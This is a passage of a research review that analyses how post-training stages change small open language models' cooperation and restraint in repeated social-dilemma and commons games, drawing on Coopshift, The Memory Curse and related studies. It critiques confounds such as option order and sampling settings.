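For each lineage and payoff setting, Liu and colleagues subtracted the base model's restraint from that of the SFT checkpoint, then split the variance of these gaps into two parts. Differences between lineages accounted for about 90% of the variance, and differences between payoff settings within a lineage accounted for about 10%. The average drop in restraint may therefore be a poor guide to how much a particular lineage changed.

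The effective sample is seven lineages, regardless of how many decisions each one made. The average gap between SFT and Base is 34 points. If the seven lineages were a random sample of models, a 95% interval would run from about 7 to 62 points. Leaving out SmolLM2 reduces the average gap to 26 points. A drop after supervised fine-tuning looks typical for small open models, but the size of the drop in another model is almost unpredictable.

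Most of the fall in restraint happened at SFT. The later stage lowered restraint by another 7 points on average, and DeepSeekMath accounts for most of that. In the four lineages that used DPO, restraint fell by only 2 to 4 points between the SFT and Aligned checkpoints. RLHF coincided with a rise of 12 points in InternLM2 and a fall of 12 in Nemotron-Cascade. DeepSeekMath's restraint fell by 37 points after its training on mathematics. One or two lineages per method are too few to attribute these changes to the method itself, since the data and the rewards also differed. The results are still evidence against the idea that preference training reliably makes models more restrained.

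An odd pattern in the data is a reason not to read much into small payoff effects. DeepSeekMath's Aligned checkpoint held back in about 9% of decisions at θ = 0.2 and at θ = 0.8, but in 34% to 37% at the two values in between. Payoffs change steadily in one direction as θ rises, so a response to them should not rise and then fall. The base models of DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 dip at the same two middle values. Liu and colleagues originally used a single middle value of 0.5, then replaced it with 0.4 and 0.6. The pattern might therefore come from some difference between two rounds of data collection, though they don't discuss this.

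### The memory curse

All these rates come from games in which agents could see up to 40 past rounds. Much the same team had already found that a longer record often hurts cooperation, even though players can only reward or punish each other for moves they know about. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters play four games for up to 500 rounds, using nine history limits from 0 to 80 rounds. None of the games involves a common-pool resource, but in all of them a player's immediate gain conflicts with the group's.

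Most models rarely cooperated without a history of earlier rounds, but a history of two rounds made a large difference. In a public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B never contributed without a history and contributed in 75% of decisions with two rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its rate fell to 4%, a decline named the memory curse.

Cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed high in the other ten. Susceptibility to this decline does not seem to be a fixed trait of a model. The same GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma at every history limit from 1 to 80. The count includes both large and small declines, such as GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 92% to 21% in the prisoner's dilemma and Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in a trust game.

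Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether models cooperated less simply because the prompt was long. They kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 7% to 97% and Gemma-3-12B's from 10% to 84%, but Mistral-7B's rose only from 35% to 45%. When half of the record was real, most of the increase disappeared. For most of these models, then, the content of the record caused the low cooperation, rather than its length.

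Between the 2-round and 80-round limits, words about cooperation fell from 36 to 15 per thousand in GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning, while words about betrayal and risk fell slightly, from 14 to 13. Agents with a long record seem to write less about what cooperation could bring, but no more about being cheated. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and the drop in cooperative language could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

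They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for attention to the future. With 80 rounds ahead, its contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in three games not in the training data, for example from 35% to 100% in the trust game. About 98% of these training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate more than to think ahead.

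The experiment is still relevant to the drop in restraint in *Coopshift*. Training on examples was enough to make a model far more cooperative, so supervised fine-tuning does not inherently reduce cooperation, and the content of the examples matters. However, the experiment does not compare a model before and after post-training. The paper calls its starting model "base", but that model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

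### With and without reasoning

In the main experiment, agents reasoned in writing before each move. Liu, Li and colleagues repeated all the games with a prompt that asked only for the action. They conclude that written reasoning generally makes the memory curse worse. In their most striking example, the trust game at the 80-round limit, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every decision without written reasoning and in only 7% of decisions with it.

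That example comes from a table that lists, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most, so it overstates the typical effect. Across all 28 combinations at the 80-round limit, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7. Some of the 17 differences are small. For example, in the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two players can undercut each other's claims, Mistral-7B scored 18% without reasoning and 17% with it.

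Some of the four exceptions are large. Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game when it answered directly, but contributed in 53% of decisions when it reasoned first. Llama-4-Scout cooperated in every decision in the traveler's dilemma with reasoning, and in two thirds of decisions without it.

Removing the reasoning did not always remove the curse. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's contributions still fell from 80% to 9% as its history limit rose from 2 to 80. Every checkpoint in *Coopshift* writes a rationale before it chooses, so its results on longer records apply to agents that reason at least briefly.

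### Does post-training make the curse worse?

To compare training stages, Liu and colleagues measured how cooperation changes when the history limit goes from 2 to 40. If p_s(L) is the cooperation rate at stage s with a history limit of L, the change is

H_s = p_s(40) − p_s(2).

H is averaged over six games in which each player has two possible actions, including the resource game. A negative H indicates a memory curse. Subtracting the base model's H from the SFT checkpoint's H gives the extra decline after supervised fine-tuning.

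| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Mean, in percentage points | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |
| 95% interval | −4.8 to +2.5 | −13.2 to −3.1 | −16.9 to −5.0 |

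Every post-trained checkpoint cooperated less when it could see more of the past, and in six of the seven lineages the decline was larger than the base model's. The exception was InternLM2, whose base model's cooperation fell by 7.6 points, more than any other base model's, and post-training reduced that drop to less than 3.

SFT declines 6.9 points more than Base, with an interval from 0.2 to 13.7 that barely excludes zero. Aligned declines 9.8 points more than Base, with an interval from 2.9 to 16.7. Aligned also declines 2.8 points more than SFT, but the interval for that difference includes zero. As with restraint, most of the average change was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

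Some of the contrast may come from base models whose choices barely varied. SmolLM2's base model picked the cooperative action about 99% of the time or more in the resource game whatever the payoffs, so its change of 0.0 is weak evidence of how it uses a record. But InternLM2's and Nemotron-Cascade's base models did respond to the record, so a memory curse does not require post-training.

The resource game follows the average pattern, in which SFT checkpoints lose more restraint than base models as the record grows, and Aligned checkpoints lose more than SFT checkpoints. But the curse probably explains only a small part of the low restraint after post-training. At a history limit of 40, the SFT checkpoints are 34 points below Base in the resource game. Unless that game is far from typical, the longer record added about 7 of those points, and most of the gap was already there when agents could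 see only two rounds.

### Withdrawal and recovery

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline reinforces itself. When an agent sees that a partner took more, it takes more too. The partner sees this in the record and responds in turn. Whether the group gets stuck in this cycle depends on how readily agents withdraw cooperation and how readily they resume it. Post-training may shift this balance toward withdrawal.

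Suppose one of three copies of a model takes more in round 10. With a history limit of 2, the move drops out of the prompt after round 12, and if the others have not yet retaliated, they can continue as if it had not happened. With a limit of 40, it stays in the prompt until round 50, along with any retaliation. But a single lapse is a smaller share of a longer record, so a long history should do harm only if lapses multiply or agents give old ones a lot of weight.

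The experiment with invented histories fits this account, since cooperation mostly returned once the record of past defections was removed. So does a test in *Coopshift* in which agents made one decision in a public goods game, with records of earlier play either shown or hidden. When another round was likely, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points for SFT checkpoints and by 22 for Aligned ones. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may have affected the results, and the test left out base models. The test supports the idea that agents contribute less after seeing real play, but the claim that post-training makes them slower to resume cooperation is still a conjecture.

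### From this game to a lake

The largest models in *Coopshift* have 8 billion parameters, making them small compared with the systems people use as agents in late 2026. Larger models might lose either more or less restraint in post-training.

The result is also limited because each model played with copies of itself. If a model tends to retaliate, all three players share that tendency, and small differences between checkpoints can grow over 200 rounds. In single decisions, for instance, the Aligned checkpoints were on average slightly more restrained than the SFT checkpoints, but this order was reversed in repeated play. A post-trained agent might also behave quite differently among base models or people.

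The biggest difference between this game and a fishery is that the game has no stock that can collapse, so restraint rates do not translate simply into survival. Suppose five GovSim fishers each take the sustainable 10 tons in 65% of months and 20 tons in the rest, without adjusting as the lake shrinks. They would take an average of 67.5 tons a month and empty the lake in month two. If they held back in only 31% of months, like the average SFT checkpoint, they would average 84.5 tons and also empty it in month two. Even at 95% restraint, they would average 52.5 tons and empty it in month five. A 34-point difference in the stationary game could therefore have no effect on how long a lake lasts. An agent that watches the stock and cuts its catch in time would do far better than its restraint rate suggests.

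No published study appears to have tested a base model in a renewable commons. Recent work with GovSim still uses post-trained models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, tests GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, and names no base model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared how well paired base and post-trained models from 23 families predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. In games with several rounds, the base model was the better predictor almost ten times as often as its post-trained counterpart. This result doesn't show how the models would act as players, because a model could predict people's retaliation well without retaliating itself.

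*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test in a fishery. It compares a reference model in GovSim with versions fine-tuned to be prosocial or antisocial, both in groups made up entirely of one version and in groups where one fine-tuned agent joins four reference agents. The design can show how deliberately training a model to be prosocial or antisocial affects the fishery, but not how ordinary post-training does.

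It also shows why base models are so hard to test there. Some models failed to produce their moves in the required format, so every model in the study, including the reference, first went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent acts. A pretrained model given the same training would no longer strictly be a base model. This training might be unnecessary in a fishery where agents choose between a few labelled catches, as they choose between labelled actions in *Coopshift*.

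## Do base models hold back on purpose?

In the stationary resource game, base models chose low extraction in about 65% of decisions, roughly twice as often as SFT checkpoints. They may hold back because of the payoffs, or they may tend to give the same answer to any question, which in this game happened to be the restrained one. A model that responds to payoffs should choose differently when the payoffs change, and its choice should not depend on which option comes first in the prompt.

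### The same base models in other games

*Coopshift* includes the resource game and six others, which reward cooperation to different degrees. In the donation game, a player can pay to give something to the two others, which a selfish player would never do in a single round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, all three players benefit if at least one pays a cost. In the Assurance game, players choose between taking a safe payment and joining a project, which pays more if enough others join. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus a penalty for the higher one. The pair does best if both claim the maximum.

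The table averages each base model's choices over all payoff settings, with up to 40 past rounds visible. The percentages are shares of cooperative choices. The last column scales claims in the Traveler's Dilemma from 0 (lowest allowed) to 100 (highest allowed).

| Base model | Public goods | Resource | Donation | Volunteer's | Assurance | Traveler's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 4 |
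| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 91% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1 | 98% | 84% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 27 |
| Mistral | 48% | 63% | 48% | 51% | 73% | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 41% | 37 |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 48% | 2% | 57% | 96% | 86 |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 26% | 1% | 91% | over 99% | 58 |

SmolLM2 gave the cooperative answer almost every time in all five two-option games, and DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1 came close to doing the same. These answers probably don't reflect a judgement about the resource, since the models gave them even when cooperating lowered their own payoff more or helped others less.

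Mistral's base model was just as unresponsive in the public goods game, but its contribution rate was close to that of a coin toss. When Liu and colleagues lowered each player's return on a contributed unit from 0.8 to 0.4, the net cost of contributing it tripled from 0.2 to 0.6. Mistral contributed in 47.9% of decisions at both returns.

OLMo 3 and Qwen3, by contrast, almost never donated and almost always joined the project in the Assurance game, where joining can also be the selfish choice. Always picking the same position in the list could not produce both results unless the options were ordered differently in these games.

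SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1 averaged 91% restraint in the resource game, compared with 45% for the other four base models, but they also showed the least sign of understanding the game. Without those three lineages, the drop in restraint from Base to SFT shrinks from 34 points to 18. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 were the two base models that most clearly distinguished between the games. After supervised fine-tuning, restraint fell in OLMo 3 and rose in Qwen3. Sorting models after seeing their results is a loose method, and two lineages can't establish a rule.

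SmolLM2's large drop in restraint may also not reflect the loss of a cooperative disposition, because the model began to distinguish between games at the same time. After supervised fine-tuning, it still cooperated in about 95% of decisions in the Assurance game, but in only 10% in the donation game and 14% in the resource game.

### Could the order of the options explain it?

SmolLM2's base model claimed almost the lowest amount allowed in the Traveler's Dilemma, which is hard to reconcile with a cooperative disposition because a cooperative player should claim a high amount. If the two-option games listed the cooperative option first, and the Traveler's Dilemma listed claims from lowest to highest, a model that always picked the first option would produce both the cooperation in those games and the low claims in this one.

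This is an inference, because *Coopshift* does not print its prompts or report the order of the action labels or whether that order was ever swapped. *The Memory Curse*, which supplied part of the experimental framework, offers some indirect support. In that paper, Liu and colleagues labelled the cooperative action in the public goods game A₀ and the highest claim in the Traveler's Dilemma A₃, which suggests that one list began with the cooperative action and the other with a low claim. But *Coopshift* uses newly collected games, so its labels may differ.

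Only SmolLM2's results fit a strict habit of picking the first option. DeepSeekMath, Llama-3.1, Mistral and InternLM2 claimed between 27 and 37 on average, well above zero but below the 50 that random picks would give. A weaker lean toward the start of the list might still explain why supervised fine-tuning reduced average cooperation in every two-option game but raised the average claim in the Traveler's Dilemma from 40 to 67. A general loss of cooperativeness should have lowered claims. If training weakened a preference for early options, it could have both reduced cooperation and raised claims.

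How invalid answers were handled could also matter, and *Coopshift* does not describe it. A base model might write a rationale without ever naming an action. A program that counted such answers as the first option would inflate that option's score, while one that asked again would keep only the answers that fit the format. Base models are especially prone to this problem. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, they put about 90% of their probability on words that named a decision when the prompt ended with the opening of a structured answer, but less than 10% when the prompt had a plainer ending.

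Sampling settings can turn a mild preference for one label into a constant answer. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which raises the odds between two labels to the power of 1/0.7, and a top-p of 0.8, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 80% of the probability. Suppose a model gives one label 73% and the other 27%. If the software applies temperature first, as is common, odds of 2.7 to 1 become about 4.1 to 1, and the likelier label's probability rises to just over 80%. Top-p then removes the other label, so the model gives the same answer every time. A rate above 99% can therefore come from a much weaker preference, although the settings apply to every checkpoint and so do not by themselves favour base models.

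Researchers could easily test the order explanation by running each game twice, with the restrained option first in one version and second in the other. If SmolLM2 only follows position, its restraint rate should fall from over 99% to under 1%. If the rate stays high, something about the action itself, such as its meaning or wording, must explain the choice.

### Evidence that some base models weigh the payoffs

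The best evidence against a pure habit comes from OLMo 3. Its base model chose low extraction in 57% of decisions when the advantage of taking more was smallest and in 43% when it was largest. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line through the rates at all four payoff values. For OLMo 3 in the resource game, the line falls 12.7 percentage points from end to end, with a standard deviation of 8.8 across five runs. We would expect a drop if the model responds to payoffs, but the size of this one is uncertain.

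In the Volunteer's Dilemma the same model's fitted drop is 48.8 points, and a simple benchmark helps to interpret it. Let B be the benefit that each player gets if anyone volunteers, c the cost of volunteering, and v the probability that each of the other two players volunteers. A volunteer earns B − c. A player who does not volunteer earns B unless both others hold back too, which gives an average of B(1 − (1 − v)²). A selfish player is indifferent between the two when

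(1 − v)² = c/B, or v = 1 − √(c/B).

If all three players volunteer with this probability, none of them can gain in that round by changing course.

| Cost as a share of the benefit | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish benchmark | 65% | 39% | 21% | 6% |
| OLMo 3 base model | 83% | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| SmolLM2 base model | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

OLMo 3's volunteering rate falls by 53 points from the lowest cost to the highest, close to the benchmark's fall of 58. It also volunteers more than the benchmark at every cost, so it may lean somewhat toward cooperation in addition to responding to payoffs. The fitted drop for its SFT checkpoint is only 15 points, so post-training made OLMo 3 less responsive to cost in this game.

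Base models also respond to information in the prompt about future rounds, but not strongly. When the instructions described a likely next round instead of a final one, restraint in the resource game rose by an average of 6 points for base models, compared with 14 for SFT checkpoints and 25 for Aligned ones.

The base models of InternLM2 and Qwen3 also responded to the record of past rounds, but this does not show that they were reasoning about their partners. A text predictor given 40 rounds of mostly high extraction may simply continue the pattern. This seems the more likely explanation for InternLM2, whose base model hardly responded to payoffs in any game.

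### Reading a model's answer layer by layer

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) examines the internals of Llama-3-8B in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a selfish player would always defect.

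Llama-3-8B processes text in 32 layers. Each layer adds to a vector, a long list of numbers that carries the model's computation at that point in the text. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens is a method that applies this final step early, after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then compared only the two action words:

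leaning toward cooperation = p(Cooperate) / (p(Cooperate) + p(Defect)).

In the base model, the leaning toward cooperation passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high to the end. The instruction-tuned model leaned toward defection through layer 23, then shifted toward cooperation, reaching 0.95 at layer 30 before falling to 0.39 at the final layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative leaning comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it. They suggest the model learned it from human writing, which they describe as mostly cooperative in tone, but they did not test this.

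The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, point in the same direction, since its base model cooperated far more often than its post-trained checkpoints did. But the method has several weaknesses as evidence that base models hold back on purpose.

The measure ignores how likely the model is to write either word. If "Cooperate" had a probability of 0.2% and "Defect" 0.1%, the leaning would be 0.67, even though the model would almost certainly write something else. This matters here because the instruction-tuned model's most likely continuation began "Please respond with your answer". Readings from earlier layers need even more caution, since training fits the final step only to the last layer's output.

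The leaning also poorly predicts what a model does after it reasons. Llama-3-70B ended with a leaning of 0.82 toward cooperation, but it defected in practically every round when it could think step by step. The results table in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's paper contradicts their claim that the final readings match the models' behaviour after step-by-step reasoning. The readings agree better with direct answers, where the 70B model always cooperated and the 8B model almost always defected.

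In the instruction-tuned model, the late swing also depended on how the choices were labeled, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". In other games with these neutral labels, the shape of the curve depended on which label the prompt listed first. The researchers did not repeat this test on the base model, so its leaning of 0.99 could come from the word "Cooperate", that word's position in the prompt, or the situation the game describes.

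The comparison with the base model also used an older set of randomly generated prompts. On such prompts, the instruction-tuned model peaked at about 0.80, not 0.95, so small differences between peaks mean little. The difference in the final layer is much larger and probably more reliable.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos showed that they could control the decision from inside the instruction-tuned model. As they set the strength of one direction in the vector at layer 22 to higher values, the leaning rose steadily from 0 to 0.93. However, when they repeated the search on new prompts, they found a different direction, which had much less effect. They did not try the intervention on the base model.

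### What base models predict about people

Base models also seem to contain a great deal of information about how people behave in games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, and the base models lead. Each model received a transcript up to the point where a person had to decide, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. The model in each pair whose probabilities correlated better with people's actual choices won.

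| Decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying after a seller's message | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format does not explain the base models' lead in the four kinds of repeated game, because they still won about five to one when both models received the same plain-text prompt. They did equally well when both received the post-trained model's chat format.

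The advantage reversed when there was no history, with post-trained models winning in one-shot games, lotteries and the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, they led 61 to 32 in round one but trailed 4 to 82 from round two onward. The paper's explanation is that post-training shifts models toward how people ought to act, which helps them predict simple decisions but leads them to miss retaliation and reciprocity. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were indeed closer to the game-theoretic solution.

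A simpler possibility is that base models predict that people will repeat themselves. That might help in the repeated matrix games, but it cannot explain their predictions in bargaining. Accepting an offer ends the game, so a person who is still bargaining has only rejected offers, and a model that copied the past would always predict another rejection. If it gave the same probability every time, its predictions would not correlate with people's choices. Many base models can therefore use the details of an interaction when the format is suitable, even if SmolLM2 shows no sign of doing so in *Coopshift*.

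*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for base models well beyond games. The study assembled about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to each response. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

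Post-trained models often give more predictable answers than people do, but Binz and colleagues found that this could not be the only reason post-training makes models less human-like. Fine-tuning on people's responses in experiments made the model Centaur better at predicting people, even in tasks that were new to it. Whether further training makes a model less human-like therefore seems to depend on what developers train it to do.

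The data may explain why these results seem to conflict on one-shot decisions, where *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* favours post-trained models. Each transcript in Binz and colleagues' collection covers a participant's whole session, so a model usually sees many of that person's earlier answers before it predicts the next one.

### Why good prediction does not protect a lake

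Correlation does not measure how often a model would restrain itself. Suppose a person cooperates for two rounds and then defects for two. One model assigns cooperation probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and another assigns 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Both sets of probabilities correlate perfectly with the person's choices. If each model then played its own most likely action, the first would cooperate in every round and the second in none.

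Binz and colleagues' measure penalises probabilities that are too high or too low overall, but even a perfect predictor would only reproduce what people do. A model that imitated the people in Ostrom's laboratory experiments would overharvest when it could not talk to the other participants and harvest less when it could. To sustain the lake in both situations, it would sometimes have to act differently from the people it predicts.

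Prediction tests also leave out the consequences of the model's own choices. Each transcript records what a real person did, so a wrong prediction does not change the next decision. In a fishery, an agent's catches affect how much stock is left for it to fish later.

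## Does post-training create a general disposition to cooperate?

Zephyr, one of the seven lineages in *Coopshift*, cooperates much more in the public goods game than in the stationary resource game. When Liu and colleagues had its Aligned checkpoint play copies of itself, it contributed in 84% to 91% of decisions in the first game, depending on the payoffs, but chose low extraction in only 30% to 33% in the second. A model with a prosocial disposition should cooperate in both games, since in both everyone does worse if nobody cooperates.

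The last stage of Zephyr's training, DPO, widened the gap. Between the SFT and Aligned checkpoints, average contributions rose from 54% to 89%, but restraint in the resource game fell from 35% to 31%, and giving in the donation game fell from 27% to 15%. If DPO had strengthened a general tendency to help the group, all three rates should have risen.

### Similar payoffs, different choices

An agent can have good reasons to act differently in two games if the payoffs differ, but some settings of the public goods and donation games have almost the same payoffs. In a three-player public goods game where each player gets 0.4 points for every point anyone contributes, a player who contributes 1 point loses 0.6 overall, and the other two gain 0.4 each. In one setting of the donation game, a donor also loses 0.6, and the others gain 0.42 each. The main remaining difference is that players start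 each round with 2 points instead of 1.

Zephyr's Aligned checkpoint contributed 84% of the time at that return and donated 15% of the time at the matching ratio of benefit to cost. These averages include other group sizes and costs, but that can't explain the gap. Even if the checkpoint always contributed in groups of five, it must have contributed at least 68% of the time in groups of three. Even if it never donated at the other two costs, it can't have donated more than 45% of the time at this one. The gap probably comes from how the prompts present the two decisions, although 200 rounds of self-play can turn a small initial difference into a large one.

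The other lineages are uneven too. The table shows each Aligned checkpoint's cooperative choices, averaged over all payoff settings, with up to 40 past rounds visible.

| Aligned checkpoint | Public goods | Resource | Donation | Volunteer's | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 46% | 38% | 35% | 49% | 80% |
| Zephyr | 89% | 31% | 15% | 55% | 82% |
| Tülu 3 | 30% | 30% | 6% | 34% | 74% |
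| Nemotron-Cascade | 41% | 23% | 3% | 58% | 69% |
| DeepSeekMath | 4% | 22% | 4% | 14% | 75% |
| SmolLM2 | 36% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 97% |
| OLMo 3 | 13% | 9% | 1% | 37% | 68% |
| Mean | 37% | 23% | 10% | 40% | 78% |

Cooperation is highest in the Assurance game, where joining the project can also be the selfish choice, and lowest in the donation game, where the giver always loses points. Low restraint in the resource game doesn't always hurt the group, but every donation adds more to the others' points than the giver loses. Even so, six of the seven checkpoints donated 15% of the time or less.

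The models rank somewhat similarly across games. InternLM2 and Zephyr rank in the top two in the public goods, resource and donation games, and OLMo 3 is last or second to last in all three. The rank correlation is 0.71 between the public goods and resource games and 0.86 between the resource and donation games. Seven models are too few to draw strong conclusions, but the results are consistent with a weak general tendency that is usually outweighed by the effect of the particular game.

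InternLM2 has the most even profile, with rates between 35% and 49% in four of the five games. Its base model was already about as even, so some of this evenness may come from choices that were close to random before post-training, rather than from a moderate but steady disposition to cooperate.

Telling Aligned checkpoints to expect another round made them much more restrained in the resource game but lowered their contributions in the public goods game by 4 points on average.

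### One decision and two hundred

Liu and colleagues also asked each checkpoint for single decisions, with no past rounds and no mention of future ones. In the resource game, Aligned checkpoints, which come from the later stage of post-training, held back 3.5 percentage points more often than SFT checkpoints in single decisions, but 7.1 points less often in repeated play.

Neither figure is a good guide to a particular model, because the standard deviation across lineages is 22 points for single decisions and 15 for repeated play. Five of the seven lineages showed a drop between the two. The average drop was 10.6 points, but the 95% interval for the average change runs from about −28 to +7. The result is clearer in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where Aligned checkpoints went from 2.7 points above SFT to 7.3 points below it, and the difference shrank or reversed in every lineage.

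In the public goods game, Aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more often than SFT checkpoints in single decisions, and this gap was fairly consistent across lineages. The average advantage disappeared in repeated play, so the single-decision results alone don't show that preference and reward training makes models more generous in general.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two copies of an agent play each other, and each responds only to the other's last move. It cooperates with probability p after the other cooperated and with probability q after the other defected. If x(t) is the chance that an agent cooperates in round t, then

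x(t + 1) = p × x(t) + q × (1 − x(t)).

The rate settles where x(t + 1) equals x(t), which is at

x = q / (1 − p + q).

The opening move does not affect the long-run rate of cooperation. Suppose one agent always cooperates at first, then cooperates 95% of the time after cooperation and 5% after defection. Two copies of it settle at 50% cooperation. A second agent opens with cooperation only 80% of the time, but then cooperates 98% of the time after cooperation and 30% after defection. Two copies of it settle at about 94%. A test of a single decision ranks these agents in the wrong order because it doesn't measure how they respond to defection.

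Real checkpoints can base their choices on more than the last move. The prompts in repeated tests also add a long-run goal, so these tests differ from tests that ask isolated questions in more than feedback. Still, a fishery depends on hundreds of catches, each made after seeing the earlier ones, and an agent's answer to an isolated question about fishing covers only its first catch.

### Seven checkpoints of one model

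Nvidia published checkpoints from six successive stages of Nemotron-Cascade's post-training, so the different kinds of post-training can be studied one at a time. Liu and colleagues tested all six checkpoints and the base model on the same payoff settings. The table gives average cooperation over five games, including the resource game. The last column gives the fitted fall in cooperation, in percentage points, from the payoffs that most favour cooperation to those that least favour it, in repeated play with up to 40 past rounds visible.

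| Checkpoint | What the new stage rewarded or taught | Single decision | Repeated play | Fall as payoffs worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Predicting text | 55.4% | 46.0% | 5.3 |
| SFT | Imitating example responses | 39.9% | 45.5% | 12.1 |
| RLHF | Answers that people would prefer | 55.9% | 38.6% | 12.6 |
| Instruction-following RL | Obeying explicit limits on the response | 67.1% | 53.1% | 0.8 |
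| Mathematics RL | Correct answers | 65.8% | 54.2% | 6.8 |
| Code RL | Programs that pass tests | 61.4% | 53.4% | 12.6 |
| Software-engineering RL | Repairs that resemble a reference fix | 62.4% | 52.0% | 12.8 |

Whether post-training appears to increase cooperation in repeated play depends on which checkpoint is compared with the base model. Cooperation was 7 points lower than the base model's after RLHF, but 7 points higher one stage later. Yet RLHF raised cooperation in single decisions by 16 points, so one training step can move the two measures in opposite directions.

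Cooperation in repeated play rose most, by 14.5 points, when training rewarded the model for obeying explicit limits on its responses, a goal with no obvious connection to sharing. At that stage, cooperation almost stopped responding to payoffs, as it would if the model had a fixed habit of picking the cooperative action. The payoff response returned in later stages while cooperation stayed above 50%, so the higher rate didn't depend on ignoring the payoffs. The measured payoff response varies by 4 to 10 points between repeated runs, so smaller changes in it may be noise.

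Reinforcement learning on mathematics hardly changed cooperation here. But in DeepSeekMath, the same broad kind of training coincided with a large fall in restraint, and contributions in the public goods game dropped from 36% to 4%. Evidently, we can't reliably predict a training stage's effect on cooperation from its name.

These results come from one model lineage, and each checkpoint reflects the effects of earlier training stages. They are also averages across five games, so instruction-following training may have raised cooperation in the other four without changing it in the resource game.

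### Differences between developers

The lineages in *Coopshift* are small and open. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 post-trained models from seven developers, including several large commercial ones, on 38 games. Scores in coordination and competition were similar across models, with every model coordinating in 62% to 85% of rounds. But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

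The cooperation score pools ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Another is a commons game in which players share 100 units and everybody gets nothing if the total harvest exceeds 70. Affonso gives no separate result for this game, so the score is weak evidence about shared resources in particular.

Affonso argues that pretraining gives models their common competitive skill, while each developer's alignment procedure shapes how much they cooperate. Anthropic's four larger models fit this account, all scoring between 69% and 72%. But OpenAI's models vary much more, from 1.5% to 53.7%, as do Google's, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the 25 published rates, compared with an average of 25% if the models were sorted at random into seven groups of the same sizes.

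Part of the difference between models also comes from their opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies. The nine frontier models played only the scripted strategies, once per combination of game and opponent. All four of the high-scoring Claude models are in the frontier group, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39.8%, is in the group of 16.

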